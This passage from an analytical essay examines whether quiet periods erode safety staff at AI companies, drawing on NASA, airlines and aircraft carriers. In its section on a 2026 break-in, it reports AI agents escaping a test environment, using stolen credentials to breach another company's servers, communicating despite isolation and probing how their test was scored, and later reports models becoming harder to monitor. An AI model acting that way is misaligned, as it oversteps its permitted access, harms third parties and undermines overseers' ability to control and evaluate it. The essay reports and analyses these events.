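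The tipping point in this case is 38% of the ideal level. It falls to 7% if managers react less strongly (γ = 1.25) and rises to 72% if they react more strongly (γ = 1.75), so that a much smaller setback can ruin the company. If γ is 1 or less, there is no tipping point and the company always recovers.

Above the tipping point, neglect does little lasting harm, so managers may wrongly conclude that it is safe. A manager who cuts training in one downturn and still meets her targets will probably earn praise, so she may also cut maintenance in the next. In one simulation, a company recovered fully from a temporary 25% drop in revenue, but a 30% drop destroyed it. Its managers could not have learned from surviving the smaller drop how close the company had come to collapse.

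Luck makes the lesson more misleading. When Rahmandad and colleagues simulated large numbers of companies, those that neglected upkeep most and still survived were disproportionately the ones with unusually strong demand. Other managers would be tempted to copy them because their revenue was steady and their results were above average. Companies that had followed the same policy with worse luck had not survived, so managers would not have them as a warning.

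The model deals with revenue rather than rare failures. The effects of neglecting safety could take even longer to appear, because neglect may not reduce sales until a serious failure occurs. Rahmandad and colleagues make a similar point about industrial accidents, which often follow years of inadequate training and maintenance that nobody recognised as dangerous. But their model also suggests that many cuts are harmless, so a cut in safety staff doesn't by itself show that a company is heading for disaster.

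### Organisations that stay safe through a calm

Airlines, like the US Navy's reactor programme, have stayed safe through a long calm period. After a crash near Buffalo in February 2009, large US passenger airlines and their regional partners had no crash that killed more than one person until January 2025. They made well over 100 million flights in that time. By the rule of three, the risk of such a crash was probably less than 3 in 100 million flights.

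Desai thinks airlines became safe by learning from failures. The University of Colorado Denver quotes him saying that older airlines, which have more experience of failure, have fewer accidents. But *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists an airline study among those with the same statistical problem. Older airlines may also be safer because the dangerous ones went out of business.

But airlines can learn without waiting for crashes. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report near misses and mistakes. Pilots who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. These reports help make up for the shortage of incidents to learn from at safe companies. Liu and Triantis also found this shortage in a simulation, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*.

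In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley began to study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, where even the most junior sailors on the flight deck could stop flights if they saw a danger, and would not be punished for an honest false alarm. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor once reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony.

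Aircraft carriers also stayed safe even though most of their crew moved on within a few years. They trained newcomers constantly, and experienced sailors passed on what they knew before leaving. An organisation can therefore lose skilled people and still notice danger, if it replaces them and gives the replacements enough practice. Carrier crews had an advantage over AI evaluators because they launched and landed planes every day and saw small problems all the time.

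Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described what high-reliability organisations have in common. Their staff treat small faults as possible signs of larger ones, and in an emergency they let whoever knows most about the problem decide, regardless of rank. An AI company that worked this way would let a junior evaluator with a worrying test result delay a release while someone investigated.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, as the Columbia board did with the Navy's reactors, so it couldn't show how many organisations with the same habits had failed. Scott Sagan made a related criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls in the history of American nuclear weapons, including false warnings of attack, and argued that the excellent record owed more to luck than it seemed.

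The way the airlines' calm ended supports some of this caution. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that planes and helicopters had come extremely close to each other near the airport 85 times in a little over three years. The aviation regulator already had this data because good reporting had continued through the calm, but it had not acted on it.

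### Whether the people who left would have caught the failure

None of these studies directly measures whether the people who left were the ones who would have caught the failure. Haunschild and colleagues counted patents and trials, Madsen and Desai counted launches, and Anand, Gray and Siemsen used inspection results. Ellul and Yerramilli came closest, but they scored banks on the risk officer's position and pay, so a bank's score would not change if it replaced an excellent risk officer with a poor one on the same terms.

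Individual cases don't settle the question either. The Columbia engineers had lost the help of more experienced colleagues in California, but nobody knows whether those colleagues would have read the damage prediction differently or whether managers would have listened to them.

A proper test would need to record which faults each employee could detect before anyone left. A company that plants faults to test its evaluators could compare the past scores of those who later resigned with the scores of those who stayed. If both groups had found the same faults equally often, losing those who resigned might matter less than their colleagues feared. If those who resigned had found faults that everyone else missed, the company would know which skills to replace. It would also need to check whether managers had acted on those findings.

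## Safety staff at AI companies from 2020 to 2026

AI companies have lost safety staff in both quiet and eventful years. The table lists the main closures, resignations and dismissals that became public between December 2020 and October 2026. In the last column, a serious incident is one bad enough to change a company's budgets or rules.

| Date | Company | What happened | Reason given | Reply | Serious incident shortly before? |
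|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 to Feb 2021 | Google | Lost both heads of its Ethical AI team | Dispute over a paper; alleged copying of confidential files | One head denies that she resigned | No |
| Sept 2022 | Meta | Closed its Responsible Innovation team | Wanted product teams to do the work | Meta said most members would do similar work elsewhere | No |
| Nov 2022 | Twitter | Laid off nearly all of its AI ethics team | Heavy financial losses | None known | No |
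| March 2023 | Microsoft | Closed its ethics and society team | General job cuts | Microsoft said it had added similar staff elsewhere | Only a minor one |
| Nov 2023 | Meta | Broke up its Responsible AI team | Wanted the staff to work on generative AI | Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI | No |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | Fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team | Alleged leak | He blames a memo he wrote about security | No |
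| May 2024 | OpenAI | Dissolved Superalignment after both its heads resigned | One head said products came before safety | OpenAI defended its record | No |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | Closed its AGI Readiness team as its leader left | He wanted to publish freely | OpenAI offered to support his work | No |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Disbanded its Mission Alignment team | Routine reorganisation | All seven members moved to other teams | No |
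| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Fired a safety executive | Alleged sex discrimination | She denies it | No |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, resigned | Wanted work closer to his values | None known | No |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left | None | None | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Head of safety left; safety teams merged into research | To give safety an earlier say | Critics said safety would be less independent | Same month |
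| July 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly split up its Preparedness team | Streamlining | OpenAI denies disbanding it | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon resigned | Companies were racing each other | Anthropic had no immediate comment | Yes |
| By 1 Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Mishandling sensitive information | They deny it | Yes |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | David Robinson explained his resignation | Too little care between launches | OpenAI said it holds models back when necessary | Yes |

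### Ethics teams from 2020 to 2023

The teams that Google, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft cut in these years mostly studied unfairness and other social harms in existing products. They weren't looking for rare catastrophes, so cutting them probably had little effect on these companies' chances of noticing one. But like the safety researchers who came later, they were employed to raise objections, and some of them lost their jobs in similar ways.

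Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru began with a paper on the risks of large language models. The company wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and Google told her it was accepting her resignation, which she says she never offered. Two months later it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led her team, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. In May 2021 Google said it would double its AI ethics staff to 200, so anyone judging its capacity to warn of risks by headcount would have seen the planned growth and missed the loss of the team's two leaders.

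Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven. John Montgomery, a vice president, told staff at the time that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023, even though its new Bing chatbot had embarrassed the company a few weeks earlier by insulting and threatening users.

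Financial pressure also contributed to cuts in safety staff. Twitter laid off about half its employees in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought it, and he said it was losing more than $4 million a day. Within three months, Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, Google 12,000 and Microsoft 10,000. Teams that earned no revenue were easy to cut, whether or not managers had become less worried about AI. A serious AI failure at the time might have made those teams harder to cut, but there had been none, so this can't be checked.

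### OpenAI's safety teams before July 2026

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman and Altman (2024) thanked him and said that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and helped pioneer ways to test for catastrophic ones.

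A month earlier, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, for an alleged leak. He had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comments. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security, and he says OpenAI told him it fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure.

Many of their colleagues left as well. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April 2024, estimated that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. He thought about 16 were left by August. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also warned that what people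 at a company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks, which is the assumption behind the model of selective exit.

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later. If Kokotajlo's numbers are right, AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to 1%. But his count leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products, and he may have missed replacements for some of those who left. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee in May 2024, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board.

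Some evidence suggests that the lull affected opinion in 2024. That June, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said the argument for AI safety had "begun to feel a bit tedious", because the harm from language models over the past year had been more funny than terrifying. The writer was sympathetic to people who warn about problems in advance, so if he was losing interest, managers with a product to launch may have been too. But this is one journalist's impression, and it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI cut a budget because of the lull.

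In October 2024, Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, left after more than six years. OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team and moved its members elsewhere. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, though he thought some limits were fair. He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he didn't work in the industry, because warnings from inside it often sound like hype. He was on reasonably good terms with OpenAI.

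Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned soon after Brundage. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that she was concerned about how the culture had changed since many important colleagues left. Hers is the clearest case in this record of one departure leading to another, though people usually resign for several reasons and may not mention them all.

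OpenAI also kept changing the head of its Preparedness team, which assesses whether its models could help cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Aleksander Mądry moved to other work and that his replacement, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team, and he lasted about five months. A new head needs time to learn what the team has found and which executives will listen, so this turnover may have weakened the team even while it kept all its other staff.

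### February 2026

Several people left AI companies in February 2026, for different reasons. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed a team that promoted its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team for 16 months, became "chief futurist".

In the same month, according to the radio station KFGO, an OpenAI researcher quit because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users. The company also fired a safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Neither dispute was about a rare catastrophe. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic and planned to study poetry, wrote that the world was in peril from many connected crises, including AI, and that he had seen how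 hard it is to act on one's values.

The departures at Musk's xAI followed incidents involving its chatbot, Grok. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that governments around the world had been scrutinising the company because Grok had flooded the social network X with sexual images of people who had not consented. The previous summer, Grok had praised Hitler. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, announced his exit in February, which would be surprising if incidents protect safety staff.

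Ba gave no reason for leaving and parted from Musk on friendly terms. Six of xAI's 12 founders had gone by then, including people who had run infrastructure and reasoning research. Musk had just merged the company with SpaceX, and there were reports of tension over its products' slow progress. Ba's departure looks more like part of a general exodus than a loss of safety staff.

### The break-in and the changes at OpenAI

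In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR reported in late August that agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

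TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) says the breakout had been going on for months before anyone caught it. Such a delay in catching a rare failure would be expected if calm periods drive out safety staff, but nobody has shown that the people who left in 2024 would have caught it sooner. Many of them researched how to control future models, and monitoring the computers on which OpenAI tests its agents was probably not their job.

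Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in the month of the break-in. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company then merged its safety teams into research, for the second time in less than two years. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Chen wanted safety to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics thought that safety staff who report to a head of research would find it harder to delay a product.

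TNW's article lists the other pressures on OpenAI at the time, such as an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, but doesn't mention the break-in. The merger was therefore probably public before the break-in was. If so, it can't have been a response to the outcry.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the claim and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

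The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Both describe specialists in different subjects who report to Jain, and TNW thought that nobody had lost a job. Warning capacity depends on whether anyone still has the job of combining the specialists' findings. If one team finds that a model is slightly better than expected at hacking, and another finds that it sometimes notices when it is in a test, each result alone might not stop a release, but together they could mean that the hacking test can't be trusted. Jain could make that connection if the specialists tell her about results they each consider minor.

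TNW also gave a good argument for splitting up a central risk team. Warnings sent to such a team can "be filed rather than acted on", because the people who write the assessments don't work with the people who build the models. Many other companies have moved their security specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

### Two resignations after the break-in

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies, the last four months at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He said the recent incidents had made the danger clear to him and that models were becoming harder to monitor.

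Some people online were suspicious of AI researchers who raised ethical concerns only after becoming rich, and thought that anyone who resigns in protest should say how many shares they own and have sold. Coxon answered part of this criticism. He had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. If giving up money makes a resignation more credible, his deserves some weight. But he was a researcher who may not have worked on a safety team, so Anthropic may not have lost an evaluator.

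Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He did not resign, so at least one senior person at Anthropic could evidently voice the same fear in public and keep working there.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous AI abilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and doesn't take enough care.

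Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing whatever goes wrong. He thought this was bound to cause failures, which would grow as the models improved. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports him saying that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping planes or reactors safe. He also considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes, but said he and his colleagues had been too busy to think about big ones.

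This is close to the capability trap, and it continued after the calm ended. Robinson, writing after the break-in, described the sprint as still going on. OpenAI replied that it was improving its security and monitoring, working more with outside evaluators, and holding models back when it needed to slow down.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

By 1 October, OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the break-in, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Both studied whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, the three said they had followed the working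 norms of the time.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had clearly violated its policies on sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports a spokesperson's claim of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' work and denied that the company had fired them for raising concerns. OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies or information involved.

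The researchers described three different situations:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was following the company's policies, which it was still writing at the time.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He said that his managers knew what he was doing and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
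- Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it hadn't. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology publication, about OpenAI's newest models being harder to monitor.

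Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reasons for not publishing the details of a confidentiality case, and employees who have lost their jobs have reason to leave out whatever reflects badly on them. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported a comment by Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but said it mattered a great deal what kind of information these three had mishandled.

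Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost people who knew its most serious failure in detail. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also drew attention to their part in the investigation. The dismissals may affect other staff even if they were justified. An evaluator who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of following it, so the safest response is to talk less to outside evaluators. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing clear rules on what staff may share and with whom, without discussing the three cases.

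### Evidence that safety gained authority

OpenAI became more willing to stop its own work after the break-in. In early August it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company classed as critical. In late September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (KFBK News Radio, 2026) calls this a delay, but *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) says OpenAI cancelled the model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

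The News International also reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about its agents' activity. Anthropic had announced within about a week of OpenAI that its own models had broken out of testing environments. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

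Shelving a finished model is expensive, and you would expect it from a company whose evaluators had authority. It also counts against the view that merging safety into research had left nobody able to stop a release. But OpenAI had held models back before. It released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse, and in 2025 it delayed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. Neither decision followed a serious incident. In September 2026 OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public while regulators watched it closely, so its lawyers may have wanted caution as much as its evaluators did.

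OpenAI also spent much more on finding out what had happened. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said that reviewing its records for unintended activity by its agents was costing more than $500,000 a day, which would come to over $180 million a year. That money pays for a response to a past failure, and it will improve OpenAI's ability to detect warning signs only if the company keeps the people and tools after the review ends.

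Some safety researchers have gained influence, and at least one safety team has grown. Paul Christiano, who led research on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In April 2026 OpenAI started a fellowship for outside safety researchers. At Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah and two colleagues wrote in August 2024 that the main team working on catastrophic risks from AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far that year. The team therefore almost doubled in the middle of the lull, when the claim predicts it should have shrunk.

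### Headcounts and retention

No leading company publishes a consistent count of its safety staff, so the best available numbers come from different years and measure different things. The retention figures come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, and cover all employees, not only safety staff.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Available figures on safety teams and leaders |
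|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | No total |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | Main team grew 39% in 2023 and 37% in early to mid-2024 |
| OpenAI | 67% | AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024 |
| Meta | 64% | No total; two teams closed in 2022 and 2023 |
| xAI | No figure | Head of research and safety left in 2026 |

These figures allow a rough comparison of how fast safety staff and other employees left OpenAI. If a third of employees leave within two years at a steady rate, about 12% leave in eight months. At that rate, about four of the 30 AGI safety staff would have left between January and August 2024, but Kokotajlo's estimate implies that 14 did. Even if he overcounted by six, safety staff left about twice as fast as other employees.

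The comparison is crude, because SignalFire measured how many people stayed for their first two years and the safety researchers may have been there longer. It still makes ordinary turnover an unlikely explanation for the 2024 departures. It doesn't cover 2026, because nobody has published a comparable count for that year.

When one company loses staff, another can gain them. Leike moved to Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, also joined Anthropic but left after about six months. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The industry may have kept most of the skill that OpenAI lost, but that would do little to help catch a rare failure at OpenAI, because an evaluator at Anthropic can't inspect a rival's unreleased models.

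### Whether calm explains the losses

If safety staff leave mainly because of calm, companies should lose fewer of them after a serious incident, and those who remain should gain authority. Events since July 2026 fit the second prediction better than the first. OpenAI slowed one model and shelved another, but within three months of the break-in it had also fired three safety researchers and lost Robinson.

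It is too early to tell from the number of closed teams whether the break-in changed anything. OpenAI closed three safety teams in the three years from July 2023 to June 2026. At that rate, you would expect about 0.4 closures in the following five months, so there was a two-in-three chance of seeing none even if the break-in had made no difference. A single closure would also be weak evidence, so whether OpenAI really disbanded the Preparedness team matters less than it seems.

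Five months may also be too short for staffing to recover. NASA's new Shuttle engineers, for example, took at least two years to train. A company that approved 50 new safety posts in August 2026 might have filled few of them by December. And managers may have decided on some of the July changes during the lull, before they knew about the break-in.

An incident, like a calm period, can trigger selective exit by driving out worried staff. Coxon and Robinson both pointed to the break-in or similar events as evidence of the danger. An incident may make managers somewhat more careful and safety researchers much more alarmed, so that the two groups disagree more than before. The company would then lose some of its most worried staff just as it was giving safety more weight.

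People's statements better support competition as an explanation. Montgomery at Microsoft, Leike and Robinson at OpenAI, and Coxon at Anthropic described pressure to release products or beat rivals. Their statements date from 2022 to 2026, both before and after the break-in. Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. People who resign have a reason to blame commercial pressure, because doing so makes the company look bad and them look good. Montgomery did not have that motive, because he was a manager explaining a decision to his own staff.

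By 2026, companies were releasing models so often that nearly any date fell within a few weeks of a launch. Google alone released four in seven weeks that autumn. This made it almost useless to check whether safety staff cuts came soon after rivals' launches. Competition also can't easily explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when its rivals were moving so fast. The memory of a recent failure seems to have influenced OpenAI more than competition did, at least for a few weeks.

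Disputes over confidentiality explain a smaller group of cases, those of Mitchell in 2021, Aschenbrenner in 2024 and the three researchers in 2026. The first two happened in quiet years. Safety staff are probably more exposed to such disputes than other employees because they need to discuss unreleased models with outside experts. A serious incident makes these disputes more likely, since it creates more sensitive information and brings in outside investigators who need to see it. Dismissals could therefore rise after a failure even at a company that treats everyone fairly.

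Reorganisation accounts for most of the closed teams, though this describes how they closed better than it explains why. OpenAI moved the members of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment to other teams, as Meta did with most of its Responsible AI staff. Fast-growing companies rearrange many departments, and OpenAI also closed its video app Sora and lost 12 executives in 2026, according to a count that TNW cites. Its safety teams may have had the same instability as the rest of the company. But if a safety team loses its leader and its work stops, there may be no customers to complain, as there would be for a product team.

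The differences between companies are the best evidence that calm was not the main cause of departures. During the same lull in 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind's main safety team nearly doubled, and Anthropic hired prominent safety researchers from OpenAI, which lost about half of its AGI safety staff. Something specific to OpenAI must have caused much of that loss. Kokotajlo mentioned one possible cause, the crisis of November 2023. The board fired Altman and then took him back, and three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo called this the point of no return, though his own doubts had begun earlier.

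Calm could still have made it easier for OpenAI to let these people go. In May 2024 the company could dissolve a team that worked on hypothetical future dangers without facing questions about a recent disaster. But many respected researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also thought the danger was exaggerated, so a manager who agreed didn't need a calm record to justify the decision. After July 2026, OpenAI had to defend every such change in public, and it contested the report about Preparedness within a day. Incidents seem to have made it harder for companies to cut safety staff visibly, even if they haven't stopped companies from losing them.

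### The staff nobody hears about

A list of departures gives a gloomy picture because people who stay rarely announce it. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day. If the leading companies together employed 500 safety staff and lost only 10% of them a year, 50 people would leave annually, or about one a week. If the companies hired more than 50 people a year, journalists could report departures every week while the teams grew.

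The press has also probably become more likely to report departures since the break-in. An editor who would have ignored Robinson's resignation in 2025 had good reason to cover it in October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents made headlines. Some of the apparent rise in departures may therefore come from increased coverage. Non-disparagement agreements make the rise look larger too, because until 2024 they kept some people who left OpenAI from saying why.

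According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, named after Wang's term for slowing AI development to a safer speed. That is about 13 times as many people as Kokotajlo counted in AGI safety at the start of 2024. Most of the signers presumably work on something else, and signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues takes less courage than delaying a release. But OpenAI still had worried employees after losing many of its safety staff.

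## Ways to keep posts, money and authority through a lull

Worried employees can do little in an emergency if they lost their budgets or their say over releases during a quiet decade. Organisations in other dangerous industries have tried to protect safety staff before the next lull, usually just after a disaster, when managers still agreed that this was necessary.

### NASA's technical authority

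Before NASA lost Columbia, the managers responsible for the Shuttle's budget and schedule could also approve exceptions to its technical requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted independent engineers to control these exceptions. In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the board predicted that NASA's energy after the accident would "inevitably dissipate over time", so it asked for permanent changes to the organisation and yearly reports to Congress on their progress.

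NASA addressed this problem with a system it calls technical authority. Engineers, safety specialists and doctors oversee each project but report through their own chain of command, not to the people who run the project, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. They also have some separate funding, and either side can appeal a disagreement as far as the head of NASA. If this works, cautious staff keep their funding and status even when project managers have stopped worrying.

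In June 2006, Shuttle managers wanted to launch mission STS-121. NASA's chief engineer and Bryan O'Connor, still its head of safety, objected because foam might again break off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, heard their appeal and approved the launch, and the crew came home safely. Griffin (2013), in *The Role of Governance*, wrote that the process had "worked well". One safe flight doesn't prove that he made the right choice, but he knew about the objection when he made it. In 2003, the engineers' request for pictures of Columbia's wing never reached the head of NASA.

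Some members of the panel that checked NASA's preparations to fly again wrote that the agency still suffered from "smugness substituting for knowledge" (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*).

NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003, which sends small teams of specialists to examine difficult technical problems. The centre can't overrule a project, but it can take a disagreement to NASA's chief engineer and then to the head of the agency. Projects at first resisted lending it their best people, and Shuttle managers doubted that outsiders could understand their systems quickly enough. By its fifteenth year, the centre had made more than 850 assessments, or about one a week, according to NASA's *A Look Back*. Its staff also worked on satellites and fighter aircraft, and helped Chile rescue 33 trapped miners. This work kept them in practice when no spacecraft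 was in trouble and gave NASA results to justify the centre's funding. An AI company could similarly have its evaluators investigate ordinary product failures between tests for rarer ones.

Independent safety authority can still weaken during a calm period. At NASA's request, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues simulated the agency's new system of independent technical authority 200 times with slightly different assumptions (*Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, 2005). In more than three-quarters of the runs, the system kept risk low for a long time, but its effectiveness slowly fell because success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources elsewhere. In the other runs, the technical authorities lost credibility early. Accidents then brought more money for safety, but the authorities had too little influence left to use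 it well, and overworked staff approved exceptions just to keep the Shuttle flying.

The researchers built complacency into their model, as Lyneis and Madnick did, so their more useful result concerns early warning signs. The number of exceptions rose only once the danger was growing fast. A better sign was whether the best engineers still wanted to work for the technical authority, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. An AI company could track who applies for its evaluation posts, who turns them down and who leaves.

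In 2018 NASA reviewed whether its technical authority system still did what the Columbia accident board had intended. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that the original proposal was to narrow the system's scope. After comments from across the agency, senior managers kept both the scope and the separate funding, and ordered the finance chief to define a minimum core that would always have its own money.

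Keeping the structure didn't prevent the troubled flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving why they overheated. Five more failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators later heard that some people in the meetings on how to bring the crew home felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One said that disagreeing was like "pushing a rock uphill".

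The doubters prevailed, and NASA brought Starliner back empty. The astronauts returned months later in a SpaceX capsule. Another thruster failed during Starliner's descent, and investigators concluded that losing one more would have killed any crew aboard. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, published the findings in February 2026 and replaced two senior managers a week later, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. Astronauts won't fly on Starliner again until at least 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

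One root cause of Starliner's problems was a hands-off contract that left NASA knowing too little about the capsule, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline*. An AI evaluator who can stop a release but can't examine the model properly would be in much the same position.

Technical authority also needs enough people to exercise it. NASA's safety panel lists adequate resources among the four requirements for this authority, along with independence from cost and schedule, consistent standards and committed leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026). SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts are shrinking NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960.

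### Minimum staffing

American nuclear plants must keep a minimum number of operators on duty, however long they go without an accident. A plant with one running reactor must have at least four licensed operators on every shift, two of them senior, and one senior operator must always be in the control room. If someone leaves, the plant has to find a qualified replacement.

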